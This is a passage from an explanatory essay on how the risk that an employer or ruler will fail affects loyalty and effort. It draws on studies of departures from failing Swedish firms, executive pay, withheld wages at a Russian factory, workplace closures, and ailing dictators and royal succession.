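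In a typical year, about 19% of the men in the sample left their firm without claiming unemployment benefit. In the three years before a bankruptcy, this rate rose by 6.7 percentage points more at failing firms than at comparison firms. The rise was 4.2 points larger for the most talented men than for their colleagues. Since 4.2 is roughly 65% of 6.7, the paper describes the most talented as 65% more likely to leave than the average worker.

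That percentage refers only to the extra departures. On the same estimates, a top scorer at a firm close to bankruptcy was 3.7 points more likely to leave in a given year than a colleague, up from 2.4 points in the calmer years before. Most of the 4.2-point estimate comes from the comparison firms, where the gap between top scorers and the rest narrowed from 4.1 points to 1.2 over the same period. The method assumes that the gap at the failing firms would have narrowed in the same way if they had stayed healthy. Otherwise, the effect of approaching bankruptcy is nearer 1.3 points than 4.2.

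Two checks support the larger figure. Baghai and colleagues found no difference between the two groups of firms when they moved the test period back to between four and six years before the bankruptcy. The effect also shrinks as the definition of talent widens, from 65% for the top 5% of staff to 42% for the top half, as it should if ability matters.

The trust-fund idea implies that doubts about a firm's survival should increase departures most among long-serving staff. In these estimates, neither age nor length of service made a reliable difference to the rise in departures. This is a weak test, because half of the workers had been with their firm for three years or less and can't have built up much of a fund. Swedish law also protects long-serving staff from layoffs, which gives them a separate reason to stay.

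### Falling orders, layoffs and better offers

Some of these departures could be dismissals, since a failing firm may be losing orders and cutting staff. Departures into unemployment rose by 3 points, but no more for top talent than for others. This doesn't rule out dismissals among top talent, because an able worker who is laid off may find another job before claiming unemployment benefits.

Swedish law allows a better test because it requires firms with 11 or more employees to lay off their most recent recruits first. Someone who leaves before colleagues hired more recently has therefore probably chosen to go. Among people who left failing firms of that size, 28% left in this way, and top scorers were about 3 percentage points more likely to do so than the others.

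Falling demand is harder to rule out because it can both bankrupt a firm and leave its skilled people with less to do. Baghai and colleagues address this by studying exporters. When the Swedish krona rises sharply against the currencies of a firm's customers, the firm's foreign sales are worth less, whatever its finances. A firm with little debt can usually absorb the loss, but one with a lot of debt may be unable to pay its lenders.

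After a fall in demand, exporters with above-average debt became 0.7 percentage points more likely to file for bankruptcy within about three years, compared with a usual rate of 1.4%, while exporters with less debt became no more likely to file. Top talent also became 1.4 percentage points more likely, relative to colleagues, to leave the indebted exporters, but no more likely to leave the others. Both groups had suffered the same kind of loss, so the fall in demand can't by itself explain this difference. The firms with less debt had more than twice as many employees on average, but departures from the two groups had not diverged in the year before the shock.

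Better outside offers for able staff don't easily explain the pattern either. Top scorers leave more often even in good times, and the comparison with healthy firms already allows for that. To explain the pattern, offers would have to improve just when the employer got into difficulty, and only if it was in debt. Recruiters might well pursue the staff of a firm they know to be in trouble, but then the firm's doubtful survival would still have set off the departures. In an earlier draft, Baghai and colleagues found that people who left tended to stay in the same region and industry and to join smaller, younger firms. That looks more like people getting out than like market leaders poaching them.

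A 1.4-point effect is small beside the collapse at Credit Suisse described earlier. The estimates are averages over many firms, and a worker run, in which each departure prompts the next, could cause heavy departures at a few of them without moving the average much. The departures of top talent are consistent with a run but can't confirm one, since the tests don't show whether one person's resignation caused another's.

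### Who still applies

A firm can make up for departures if good people keep applying. Brown and Matsa studied job applications to major financial firms during the recession that began in 2007. As an employer's finances worsened, it received fewer applications, and the applicants were less qualified.

An applicant has no bonus to lose and owes the firm nothing, so her decision depends mainly on how long she thinks the job will last. NBER's *Job Applications to Distressed Firms*, a summary of the study, reports that a firm's employment falls by an average of 27% in the two years around a default on its bonds, and by half or more around a bankruptcy filing.

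The failing Swedish firms, by contrast, hired at nearly the same rate as before, and the share of top talent among their recruits didn't change. The two results may be compatible, because Brown and Matsa counted applications while Baghai and colleagues counted hires, and a firm that gets half as many applications can still fill its vacancies. Brown and Matsa also found the strongest effects where workers had weak protection against unemployment, and for jobs that required a college education. Sweden's protection is strong, so workers there have less to lose by taking a risky job.

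Bankruptcy law also protects wages. In the United States, recent unpaid wages rank ahead of most other unsecured debts, and in Sweden the state guarantees the wages of a bankrupt firm's staff. Both protections are capped. They make this month's wage fairly safe even when the employer may fail, though they would do less for the guard's 10,000 bonus. People without such protection would have more reason to leave early, so the Swedish and American records probably understate how fast they would leave.

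### What happens to pay at the top

A firm that may fail can change what it promises its agents. Chief executives are the easiest agents to study, because listed American firms have to publish the terms of their pay.

Carter, Hotchkiss and Mohseni (2018), in *Payday before Mayday*, examined the contracts of chief executives at more than 1,400 firms close to failure between 1998 and 2016. They looked at both the targets that boards set in advance and the sums that boards later paid. A study of payments alone would miss bonuses that gave executives an incentive but were never earned.

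As firms became distressed, their boards tied pay to more performance targets, most of them concerning cash flow. They did not make up for falling share prices by granting more pay linked to shares. Where a fall in the share price had removed much of an executive's incentive, boards relied less on share prices and earnings than before, although the usual theory predicts the opposite. One possible reason is that shares in a failing firm are worth something only if the firm survives, whereas a bonus for meeting this year's cash target can be paid while the firm still has money.

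Creditors may be another reason distressed firms use cash-flow targets. These targets were more common where secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, had more influence, and some referred directly to reducing debt. When activist investors had bought into a distressed firm, its board used earnings targets more.

Some critics suspect that executives of failing firms use their position to get easier pay terms. They can point to the video-rental chain Blockbuster, which paid its top executives $775,000 in bonuses in September 2010 and filed for bankruptcy the same month. Carter and colleagues found little sign of this in general. Boards did not pay more discretionary bonuses when firms became distressed, and the gap between bonus targets and the firm's recent results widened. The wider gap may not mean that boards set harder targets, because it would also appear if a board left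 an old target in place while results fell.

A chief executive also has a good chance of leaving before the firm fails. Among 99 firms that defaulted on their debts, half of the chief executives in office five years before the default had left by the end of the year before it. Such an executive's chance of still having the job next year can be well below the firm's chance of surviving.

Carter and colleagues also cite a study by Akins and others, which found that after a firm broke the terms of a loan, chief executives' contracts included more deferred pay but shorter vesting periods for shares. Deferred pay makes the executive a creditor of the firm, which gives him a reason to keep it alive. Ippolito made the same argument about underfunded pensions, but a chief executive has enough influence to act on that reason.

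Once a firm enters Chapter 11, the American procedure in which it keeps operating under a court's supervision while it settles its debts, it can also adopt a *key employee retention plan*, which pays named people to stay. According to Carter and colleagues, Goyal and Wang (2017) and Bharath, Panchapagesan and Werner (2014) both found these plans in widespread use, which shows how much firms in bankruptcy fear losing people. Testing whether the plans work would require comparing the people who were paid to stay with similar people who weren't, which is difficult because the firms chose whom to pay.

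Before the filing, the guard would have only the word of managers who may soon be gone. A promise that a court oversees is easier to believe, so a firm can be a more credible payer after it goes bankrupt than in the months before.

### Why debt makes a promise less believable

The firms that lost their best people after a currency shock were the indebted ones, and debt can weaken an employer's promises even if the firm is unlikely to fail. *Morale and Debt Dynamics* (Barron, Li and Zator, 2022) models why. In the model, a manager must divide limited money between repaying a creditor and rewarding a worker. No court enforces the reward, and the manager can divert or misuse the firm's revenue.

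At a monthly survival chance of 0.98, keeping the guard was worth 400 a month to her employer, or about 13,000 in all, so the employer gained by honouring a bonus of 10,000. If the firm has borrowed heavily and lenders take a quarter of everything it earns, her service is worth only 300 a month to the owners, or about 9,770 in all. If they cheat her, they save the full 10,000, while the lenders bear a quarter of the loss from her leaving. The owners will therefore keep the money, although the firm's chance of survival hasn't changed. If she knows about the debt, she will expect this and stop counting on the bonus.

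In the model, the firm does best by repaying its debts first, and the worker's effort and wages rise gradually as it does so. The effects of debt can last after the firm has repaid everything, so an agent whose principal has just paid off its debts might remain cautious for some time.

Barron, Li and Zator also found that real firms with more debt relative to their size tended to have lower morale, wages and productivity, which fits the model. The productivity finding matters here because the Swedish records show only who left, not how hard people worked before leaving.

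This evidence has other possible explanations. A badly run firm may both borrow more and demoralize its staff. Baghai and colleagues found that Swedish firms with more skilled workers carry less debt, perhaps because the firms know that such workers will leave in a crisis. Skilled workers are also better paid and more productive, so there would be some link between debt and low wages even if debt had no effect on anyone's trust.

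The result also seems to conflict with the Chicago Fed's finding that firms at higher risk of distress pay more, but both could be true. Workers who know that a job is risky want extra pay to take it, which raises wages. An indebted employer also struggles to make believable promises of rewards, which lowers the part of pay that depends on trust. Which effect is larger may depend on how much of the pay comes from promises, and on whether the comparison is between similar workers or simply between firms.

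### Late wages at a Russian factory

The firms discussed so far operated under laws that protect wages. *The Bonding Effect of Deferred Compensation* (Ananyev, Dohmen and Lehmann, 2020) studies an employer under much less restraint, a Russian factory near Moscow that made military equipment and had about 4,300 employees in 1991. The next year the government cut military spending and subsidies, and demand for the factory's products collapsed. Mass layoffs weren't an option for Russian firms at the time, so the factory withheld wages and paid them months later.

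Workers who left before repayment effectively lost what the factory owed them. The law forbade employers to withhold wages, but few workers went to court, and by the time a court ruled, inflation had eroded most of the money's value. The withheld wages therefore worked like a trust fund in Akerlof and Katz's sense, although the workers had never agreed to one.

The factory did this on a large scale twice, each time affecting more than 90% of the workforce. It returned practically every rouble but added nothing for inflation, which ran at 10% to 40% a month, so the first repayment was worth 54% of the original wages and the second 48%. So h doesn't have to mean a choice between paying and not paying, because an employer can repay the promised roubles and still deliver only about half of their value.

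The table shows how many workers left at each stage.

| Period | Never had wages withheld in that round | Still owed money | Already repaid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 1992, factory withholds wages | 473 | 0 | – |
| January to July 1993, factory repays | 15 | 2 | 348 |
| August to December 1993, factory withholds again | 389 | 0 | – |
| 1994, factory repays | 6 | 251 | 409 |

In the first round, the factory had withheld wages from about 1,600 people by the end of April 1992, and none of them left before the end of the year. At the overall rate of departure, about 20 would have left each month. After allowing for age, job, family and length of service, Ananyev and colleagues estimate that a worker who was owed money was 46 times less likely to leave at any given moment than one who wasn't.

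In the second round, workers knew that repayment would be worth only half of the pay withheld. Those already owed money still did better to wait, since they would get nothing if they left, and again none of them left while the factory was withholding pay. But workers who weren't yet owed anything could avoid the loss by leaving before their pay was withheld. Departures in that group rose from 53 a month in the first round to 78 in the second, although the group was smaller.

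Ananyev and colleagues conclude that the factory's hold on workers it owed money had weakened by the second round, partly because 251 of them left in 1994 before it had finished repaying them. The factory's totals suggest that these workers gave up very little. It withheld 336.9 million roubles in that round and repaid 336.2 million, so the 251 lost about 2,600 roubles each on average, while the typical worker had had about 113,000 withheld. They seem to have left only after getting nearly all their money back.

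The zeros in the table are so consistent that they raise doubts about the bookkeeping. If the surviving records left out debts that workers forfeited by leaving, everyone who left would appear to have been owed nothing. This omission would not affect the evidence on departures after repayment in the same way. In 1994, a worker whom the factory had repaid in full was about 22 times as likely to leave as one still waiting to be repaid.

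Ananyev and colleagues do not think the factory was using late wages to get rid of people, because it replaced many of those who left. It hired almost twice as many people a month in 1994 as in 1993, and nearly four times as many as in 1992. It also did not make up for workers' losses with later pay rises or promotions, as it might have done if it had wanted to use the arrears to keep them from leaving.

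Ananyev and colleagues cite earlier research across Russia by Lehmann and others, which found that workers with unpaid wages quit only in regions where there was plenty of other work. Between the end of 1991 and the end of 1995, the number of people who left the factory equalled three quarters of its original staff. Nearly all left by choice, so many of them must have thought they could do better elsewhere.

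The workers probably had more doubts about what repayment would be worth than about whether the factory would survive. The factory was short of cash for three years, but it kept hiring, switched to making equipment for oil and gas wells, and had steady orders again by 1996. If the workers had expected it to close, they would have valued the money it owed them less, and fewer might have waited for it.

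## Workplaces with an announced closing date

When a solvent company announces the closing date of one of its workplaces, the staff know exactly when their last period is, unlike the workers at the Russian factory, who never knew whether it would close. The company will also still be there to pay what it owes them. After such announcements, sales fell by about a fifth in the closing shops of a German bakery chain, while productivity rose in several Swedish factories. If only the fear of losing the job kept people working, output should have collapsed in both cases.

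### Fifty-seven bakeries

*The Effect of Announced Downsizing on Workplace Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2016) studies a chain of 193 shops with about 1,400 sales assistants, about seven to a shop. Most were women working part-time, with little prospect of promotion. In return they had job security, since the firm had hardly ever laid anyone off. Then the discount supermarkets Aldi and Lidl began selling fresh bread at much lower prices, and in 2014 the parent company told the chain to get rid of its weakest shops by the end of the year.

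Managers drew up a secret list of 57 shops to sell or close. In early June they announced that the chain would give up some shops, without saying which. The staff of each shop learned what would happen to it four weeks before the change. The chain sold 43 and closed the 14 it couldn't sell.

The shops on the list were already selling less than the others, so a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of the news. Adjusted only for staff hours, that comparison shows a 28% fall in sales for sold and closed shops together. Friebel and colleagues instead relied on the timing of the news. Buyers took over shops when it suited them, so the month when staff heard the news had little to do with how their shop was doing. Adjusted for each shop's past sales and the season, sales fell by 6% in the month when staff learned of a sale and by 21% when they learned of a closure. *Downsizing Announcements,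 Job Security Perceptions, and Worksite Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2021) later put the falls at 7% and 26%.

The estimate for closures is rough because it comes from only 14 shops. The margin of error in the 2016 paper runs from a fall of about 11% to a fall of about 31%. Eleven of the 14 shops also closed in the last two months of the year, which leaves less variation in timing.

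Opening hours, rotas, products and prices didn't change after the news. Customer visits, recorded mostly at the sold shops, fell by nearly as much as sales (3.7% against 4.7%). Friebel and colleagues infer that the assistants worked more slowly, which lengthens queues at busy times, and that some stopped turning up. Several district managers complained of absences, but the researchers had no attendance records to check. Some regular customers may also have switched to another baker when they heard the news, which would cut visits without any change in effort.

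The last-period problem predicts the difference between sold and closed shops. A buyer had to take over the existing employment contracts, so an assistant in a sold shop still had a job to lose. But even a closure wasn't quite a last period, since the company offered most of the staff jobs elsewhere. Many turned them down, and the teams broke up. Perhaps more strikingly, shops a month from closing kept about four fifths of their sales.

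### Why secure workers reacted more

After a closure notice, sales fell more in shops with more permanent staff. The estimated fall was roughly 29% where the share of permanent staff was 20 percentage points above average, compared with 21% at the average share. Permanent workers were less likely than temporary ones to end up unemployed, so worry and job-hunting should have distracted them less. The 2021 chapter similarly reports that sales fell more steeply where employees had felt more secure beforehand.

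Friebel and colleagues explain this by a *psychological contract*, an unwritten understanding about what each side owes the other. The workers had given effort in return for security, and they worked less hard once the firm withdrew it. Temporary workers had never expected as much security, so they had less to resent.

The calculation used for the guard predicts the same pattern without assuming resentment. Suppose every assistant earns a rent of 100 a month. A permanent assistant with a 0.98 chance of keeping her job each month has future rent worth 3,256 today, and the closure eliminates nearly all of it. A temporary assistant with three months left on her contract has less than 300 to lose, so the news changes her incentives far less.

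A staff survey from late May 2014, just before the June announcement, doesn't settle the matter. The fall in sales did not vary reliably with job satisfaction. Sales seemed to fall less in closing shops with more committed staff, which is some evidence against the broken-promise account, since committed people should feel a betrayal most. Friebel and colleagues set that result aside because so few shops closed and the sold shops showed nothing similar. The result for permanent staff comes from the same 14 closures, though a weaker version of it appears in the sold shops.

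Experiments can separate the effect of resentment from the effect of having no future with an employer. In one described in Naked Capitalism's *Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Workplace Performance* (2017), researchers hired people for a short job and then laid off some of them at random, saying that this would reduce costs. They told the others that there would be no work after the one remaining shift, and paid them when they arrived for it. The layoffs therefore couldn't affect the pay or future work of those who stayed, yet their performance fell by 12%. They also took a longer break and left earlier.

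In a laboratory experiment by Drzensky and Heinz, which Friebel and colleagues summarise, the person playing the employer could earn extra money by dismissing a randomly chosen worker. When employers did so, the remaining workers cut their effort by 43%. When the experimenters made the decision instead, the remaining workers' effort did not change. So much of the fall in effort can come from what workers think of their employer, even when the layoffs don't affect their own prospects.

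### Factories that did better at the end

*Workers' Last Performance* (Bergman and Wigblad, 1999) describes a surprising rise in productivity at four industrial workplaces threatened with closure. Researchers call this rise the *closedown effect*. Bergman and Wigblad attribute it to workers using the freedom they gained when managers lost interest in keeping the old order, rather than to fear.

Magnus Hansson, a Swedish business economist, studied ten closures, eight of them in Sweden, using the factories' own production statistics. According to the Swedish Research Council's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (2008), productivity followed the same course in every case. It fell when the company announced the closure, because people were "angry, sad, and worried about their future", and rose once the negotiations had ended and everyone knew the terms.

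Researchers divide a closure into a notice period, when the two sides are still negotiating, and a *countdown period*, which runs from the settlement to the last day. *From dusk till dawn*, an earlier thesis on the same subject, places the rise in the countdown period. It compares four closures in which management gave workers no support and reports a statistically significant rise in all four. Hansson's doctoral thesis, *On closedowns*, reports a significant rise in three of the four.

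The size of the rise is much less clear than its direction. Rydell and Wigblad, in *The Quest for CSR in Closedowns*, give some detail on closures that went well for the employees. ("CSR" is corporate social responsibility.)

| Workplace | Length of closure | Production | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmaverken pulp mill, 250 employees | 4 years, to 1989 | Best year ever in 1988, with output per worker rising | 15 left unemployed |
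| Hammar glassworks, 300 employees | About 2 years, to 1991 | Good throughout | 50 found jobs in the new businesses set up there |
| Scania vehicle plants in Falun and Sibbhult | 3 years, to 2008 | Capacity up by 30–40% | 83% of permanent staff found or were offered other work |

The record at Marmaverken is the clearest of these results because the mill was losing employees throughout. The Scania figure is weak evidence of how hard each person worked, since demand was growing and the plants had to expand to meet it.

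In most reported closures, managers dropped their productivity targets. Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson (2011), in *Goal setting and plant closure*, studied a plant that took 29 months to close and whose managers set high targets to the end. Using data on 151 employees from February 2006 and February 2007, they concluded that the targets still worked. They argue that employees gradually accepted the closure and began to see it as a step towards whatever they would do next. If so, the job still offered a future reward, though no longer from the employer.

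By contrast, *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024), which uses the largest Swedish dataset, estimates that a worker's productivity falls by about a third after she receives notice of a layoff. Its estimates range from about 28% to 46%. The paper compares firms that laid off similar shares of their staff but had to give different lengths of notice, because Swedish notice periods depend on age and length of service. The share of workers actively looking for another job rose from about 10% before the firm had reported any layoffs to around 30% after notice.

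Most of these layoffs were at firms that stayed open, so the departing workers could see colleagues keeping their jobs, a grievance that a complete closure doesn't create. The method also attributes the whole loss to the workers under notice, which overstates their share if their colleagues became discouraged too. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, found that morale in small shop teams fell after the announcement of a single departure.

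### Why output might rise

In the closing factories that Hansson studied, managers were busy with other things. Workers reorganised their own tasks, disputes ended faster, and people with no formal authority became leaders. The bakery assistants lacked this freedom because the baking routines, shop layout and rotas stayed fixed. Greater freedom could therefore explain the rise in factories and its absence in shops. Pride may also have helped, and Hansson was surprised by how committed people were to plants that were about to dismiss them. But nobody measured pride separately, and a record year is not enough to show it.

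Generous exit terms seem to matter less. According to *On closedowns*, a support programme had a positive effect on workers early in one closure but became less important later. Productivity also rose at plants that offered no support. Theory would predict this, because workers cannot lose support that everyone receives.

Hansson puts more weight on certainty. He argues that people in a closing plant eventually know what will happen to them, whereas partial job cuts leave them guessing and fighting. This seems to contradict the theory of repeated games, in which players keep cooperating if the end is uncertain but not if it is known.

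The bakeries offer a partial test. Every shop on the list had an uncertain future from early June until it received its own notice. During that time its sales held steady relative to those of the other shops, and they fell when the staff learned the date. This suggests that the certainty of closing lowered sales, rather than the risk of it. But all 193 shops had heard the June announcement, and if the rumour had lowered sales everywhere, a comparison between shops wouldn't have shown it.

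The disagreement may come from confusing certainty about whether a job will end with certainty about the terms of leaving. A worker who is unsure whether her job will end can hope to keep it, which gives her a reason to keep her record clean. Uncertainty about the terms mostly gives her something to argue about. A firm can keep its workers calmer by settling the terms, but announcing a closing date removes their hope of staying.

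Part of the rise may also have nothing to do with effort. Rydell and Wigblad chose their cases because the employees did comparatively well, and all the companies were financially sound, so they were unlikely to find a closure that ended in chaos. Hansson's ten cases are harder to dismiss because some of them offered workers no help, but with only ten closures and no comparison group of similar plants, chance or changes in demand could still explain some of the rise.

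The workforce changes too. More than 30% of the workers at Marmaverken were temporary, and by the end more than half of those at Scania were too, many of them young people who had been unemployed. Temporary workers had never expected to stay, and the bakery results suggest that such workers react least to a closure.

Departures can also raise average output per worker, even if nobody works harder. Suppose 80 workers make 100 units a day each and 20 make 60. If the slower 20 leave, the average rises from 92 to 100, or almost 9%. But the records of failing Swedish firms suggest that the ablest workers leave first, which would lower the average, so departures could move it either way. A plant with a closing date can also free time for production by no longer training people or servicing machines it will soon scrap.

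### Settled terms and broken promises

One possible explanation for the conflicting findings is that effort holds up when workers know and believe the terms on which they will leave, and falls when they feel their employer has broken a promise. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The experiments support the part about broken promises quite well, and the bakery results are consistent with it. The Swedish closures fit it badly. Wigblad, Lewer and Hansson (2007) found very strong feelings of unfairness in a closing plant, along with the self-management to which they attribute its higher productivity. *On closedowns* describes something similar. This suggests that a sense of injustice doesn't always lower effort. The effect may depend on whom workers blame and whether they still have a manager nearby to take their anger out on.

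The main evidence that settled terms help is that productivity in Hansson's factories rose after the negotiations ended. But other things changed at about the same time, including how closely managers watched workers. Cederlöf and colleagues studied notified workers whose terms were largely fixed by law or collective agreement, in a country where people have good reason to trust such terms. Those workers' productivity still fell by about a third.

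The length of notice explains at least as much. The bakery staff had four weeks, and Hansson reports that the first weeks after an announcement are bad in factories too, so the two sets of results might describe different stages of the same process. Longer notice also makes finding another job less urgent, which leaves more attention for the work. Swedish workers with an average of seven months' notice searched less intensely than those with an average of 1.6 months. The bakery shops closed after a month, so it is impossible to tell whether their sales would have recovered over a year.

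These figures measure ordinary effort, but theft and sabotage are also risks when a workplace is closing. Rydell and Wigblad cite a warning by Tang and Crofford that advance notice can lead to sabotage, a disorderly shutdown and early departures. At the Hammar glassworks, the company had set money aside to cover disruption to production during the closure, but after talks with the unions it put the money into a project to bring new businesses to the town.

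## Rulers expected to die or fall

Staff at a closing factory can usually sue the company if it withholds their severance pay. A dictator's generals can't sue him or, if he falls, his successor. They are in a similar position to people whose principal operates outside the law. But unlike factory workers, they can help decide who pays them next.

### What a sick ruler can still promise

*Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2018) explains loyalty to rulers by how many supporters a ruler needs. The *winning coalition* is the group whose support keeps the ruler in office, and the *selectorate* is the larger pool from which a ruler could draw such a group. A dictator who depends on a few generals can reward each of them lavishly, but a leader who needs millions of voters can't, and so spends mainly on things that benefit everyone. A supporter who loses a place in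 the coalition therefore gives up a great deal in a dictatorship and little in a democracy.

A rival can offer the same rewards, but his offer is doubtful because, once in power, he will probably replace some of his supporters with people he trusts more. The theory sets m, the chance that he keeps a given supporter, equal to the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, so m is small where a ruler needs the support of only a few people out of many.

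An established ruler has already chosen the people he trusts, and the theory assumes that he keeps them for as long as he lives, though Myerson's captains had to worry about that too. If his chance of surviving to the next period is s, a loyal supporter keeps her place with probability s + (1 − s)m, because his successor may keep her on. A supporter who defects keeps it with probability m. The difference is s(1 − m), so her reason to stay loyal is worth

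s × (1 − m) × the value of her place

Suppose a dictator needs the support of 10 people out of a possible 1,000, and each place is worth 1,000. While he is healthy, a rival must offer a supporter 990 more than the dictator is paying her now. If illness cuts his chance of survival, s, to 0.3, an extra 297 is enough. For an elected leader who needs 500 people out of 1,000 and gives each a place worth 50, the same illness cuts the extra amount from 25 to 7.50. The drop is 70% in both cases, but it amounts to 693 for the dictator and only 17.50 for the elected leader.

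Supporters don't have to rebel for this to matter. They can simply refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Illness in the obituaries

Leaders hide their illnesses, so nobody has a record of which supporters knew what, and when. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith worked backwards from the date and cause of death. They extended a standard database of national leaders to the end of 2016 and used obituaries to classify the deaths of 1,048 leaders who had died within ten years of leaving office. They classed 446 as chronic, meaning a long illness such as cancer that people close to the leader would probably have noticed. Another 122 were acute, such as infections that nobody could have foreseen.

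They then scored how close each leader was to death in each year in office. The score is 1 in the year of death, a half the year before, a third the year before that, and zero if death was more than five years away. They scored a leader who was killed as healthy, because nobody can say when he would have died naturally.

The main analysis covers 1,473 leaders, of whom 1,220 lost office to domestic opponents or through the ordinary rules. The table lists the five predictions and the results.

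| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Healthy leaders with small coalitions last longer than those with large ones | True of leaders who survive the first few years |
| Being close to death matters more if the illness is chronic | Risk of removal 3.7 times normal in the year of a chronic death, 2.6 times for other natural deaths |
| Risk falls over time with a small coalition and stays steady with a large one | Supported |
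| Chronic illness makes coups and revolts more likely, especially with small coalitions | Risk about 70% higher in the year before death, just short of the usual statistical standard |
| The economy does not suffer under a dying leader | Annual growth about 2 percentage points higher in the year of death |

The estimates hardly support, in proportional terms, the claim in the paper's summary that illness is most dangerous for leaders with small coalitions. In the year a leader died of chronic illness, the risk of removal was about 4.1 times normal with the smallest coalitions and 3.3 times with the largest, a difference well within the margin of error. But the estimates imply that after five years in office a healthy dictator's yearly risk of removal is about 30% of a similar democratic leader's. In the year he dies of chronic illness, it rises to slightly above that of a healthy democratic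 leader.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from supporters expecting the death. For coups and revolts, the estimates for chronic illness and for other natural deaths are almost identical, although supporters could have foreseen only the deaths from chronic illness. The non-chronic group includes about 200 deaths from heart attacks or vague "natural causes", some of which people may have expected. But when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith moved the older leaders among these into the ill group, the gap narrowed.

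Chronic illness had a large effect on removals under the ordinary rules, and other natural deaths had almost none, as the theory predicts. But those removals include retirements, so a leader who resigned because he felt ill would be counted the same way as one whose supporters had abandoned him.

To deal with reverse causation, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat illness as a random event, since nobody chooses to fall ill, and adjust for age and economic conditions. The way they handle killed leaders also makes an effect harder to find. But losing office might itself shorten a leader's life, through prison, exile or worse medical care. This is unlikely to explain many cancers, but it could explain part of the result for other deaths.

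They also looked at growth to test whether sick leaders fall because they govern badly. The theory predicts that a dying leader will spend more to keep his supporters, much as firms at risk of distress pay higher wages. The higher growth under sick leaders fits this, but it would also appear if ill leaders tended to survive only where the economy was already doing well.

### Buying time

An ill ruler's easiest defence is to keep the illness secret, because supporters who don't know about it have no reason to look for another leader. If the secret gets out, he can change which supporters he depends on. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, predict that leaders who fear a popular revolt will widen their coalitions, and that leaders who fear a coup will purge theirs.

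They first estimated each country's yearly risk of a coup and of a revolt from factors such as protests, growth and the leader's health. They then measured how the coalition's size changed over the next few years, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coalition shrank by about 0.04 where the risk of a coup was ten percentage points higher, and grew by about 0.014 where the risk of a revolt was ten points higher. When both risks were high, the direction of change was hard to predict.

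A purge gives the remaining supporters reason to doubt the ruler's promises as well as his health, so here too a fall in s can lower h.

Illness predicted coups poorly in this later work. In the middle of the scale, a leader who would die of a chronic disease within five years faced a coup risk about six points higher than a healthy leader did, but the estimated risk was lower at both ends of the scale. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect such weak results because a leader who sees a coup coming will usually prevent it. Their explanation may be true, but it means that a weak link between illness and coups can't count against their theory.

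Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army for 37 years while the economy collapsed, because he paid his supporters first. They turned on him when his health declined and they feared that his wife would succeed him.

### Mobutu, Marcos and Gaddafi

In a Hoover Institution essay, the same two political scientists describe several rulers who fell while ill. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire openly sought treatment in Europe and held a rally to celebrate his return. In 1997, when it was clear that Mobutu was gravely ill, Laurent Kabila's rebels swept across the country. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines had lupus, and his loyalists deserted him as it progressed. He lost power in 1986 and died in exile three years later.

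The Shah of Iran, who fell in 1979, is a less convincing example. He smuggled in French doctors and visited clinics under false names to hide his cancer, so it isn't clear how many of the soldiers who stood aside knew about it. All three men also faced strong opposition that had nothing to do with their health.

Muammar Gaddafi of Libya is the essay's exception. Many of his followers, whom he paid extremely well, stayed loyal to the end, and it took NATO airstrikes to stop them from crushing the rebellion. His case doesn't strictly contradict the claim about illness, because he showed no sign of being ill. But his government was in obvious danger, so by the same logic its supporters should have been looking for another paymaster.

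The essay mentions only their pay, but they may have had nowhere else to go. Someone who has served a hated ruler may face prison or death if he leaves, which makes the rent from staying very large. Suppose a ruler has an even chance of surviving each month. By the guard's formula, future rent is then worth slightly less than one month's rent. An officer who earns 600 a month and could earn 500 elsewhere has future rent worth 98, so he is easy to bribe. If leaving meant a prison cell that he would pay 2,000 a month to avoid, his rent would be 2,600 and his future rent worth about 2,550, on the same salary.

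This holds only if the other side won't take him. If the rebels pardon people who change sides early and punish those still serving at the end, the same fear gives him a reason to leave quickly. The essay doesn't cover what Libya's rebels offered, so it's unclear whether pay or fear kept Gaddafi's followers with him. Money may have been part of the reason, since the 2018 study found that leaders were safer in countries with more income from natural resources.

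### When everybody knows the heir

If followers desert a dying ruler because they don't know who will pay them next, settling the succession should help. But it can also give the heir a reason to take power early. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed that inheritance by the eldest son solves both problems, since everybody knows who the heir is and he is young enough to wait.

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In some states the elite elected the king, usually from one royal family. In others the throne passed to the king's next brother, and in the rest to his eldest son.

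| | Eldest son | Election | Next brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost the throne to domestic enemies | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Inheritance by brothers gave followers a known successor but still did worst, so the successor also has to be willing to wait.

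After Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the risk of losing the throne was still about 63% lower with inheritance by the eldest son than with election. Because kings who were already secure might have been better able to impose this rule, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared each of the 12 states that changed their rules only with itself, and found a risk about two thirds lower. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a king may change the law when he is unusually strong. Their data also leave out laws that failed at once, because they counted a new law only after one succession had followed it and the new monarch had lasted a year.

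The evidence on why the rule worked is weaker. Monarchs who came to the throne young were somewhat safer, which fits the idea that followers value a long future with the same ruler, but this result disappeared under a stricter definition of losing the throne. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been overthrown as those succeeded by sons. But Kokkonen and Sundell accept that this comparison may be distorted, because a brother who seizes the throne becomes the successor by doing so.

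Later research also suggests that relatives were less dangerous. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that relatives in 27 European monarchies protected monarchs from challenges by the elite. Male relatives protected mainly against enemies outside the family. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang, 2018) compares more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe and disputes the idea that European rulers were exceptionally secure. It puts more weight on customs of marriage and inheritance than on formal political institutions.

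A named heir lengthens the time followers expect to serve only if they think he will keep them on. Being able to guess who might succeed Mugabe made his supporters less loyal.

### Syria, December 2024

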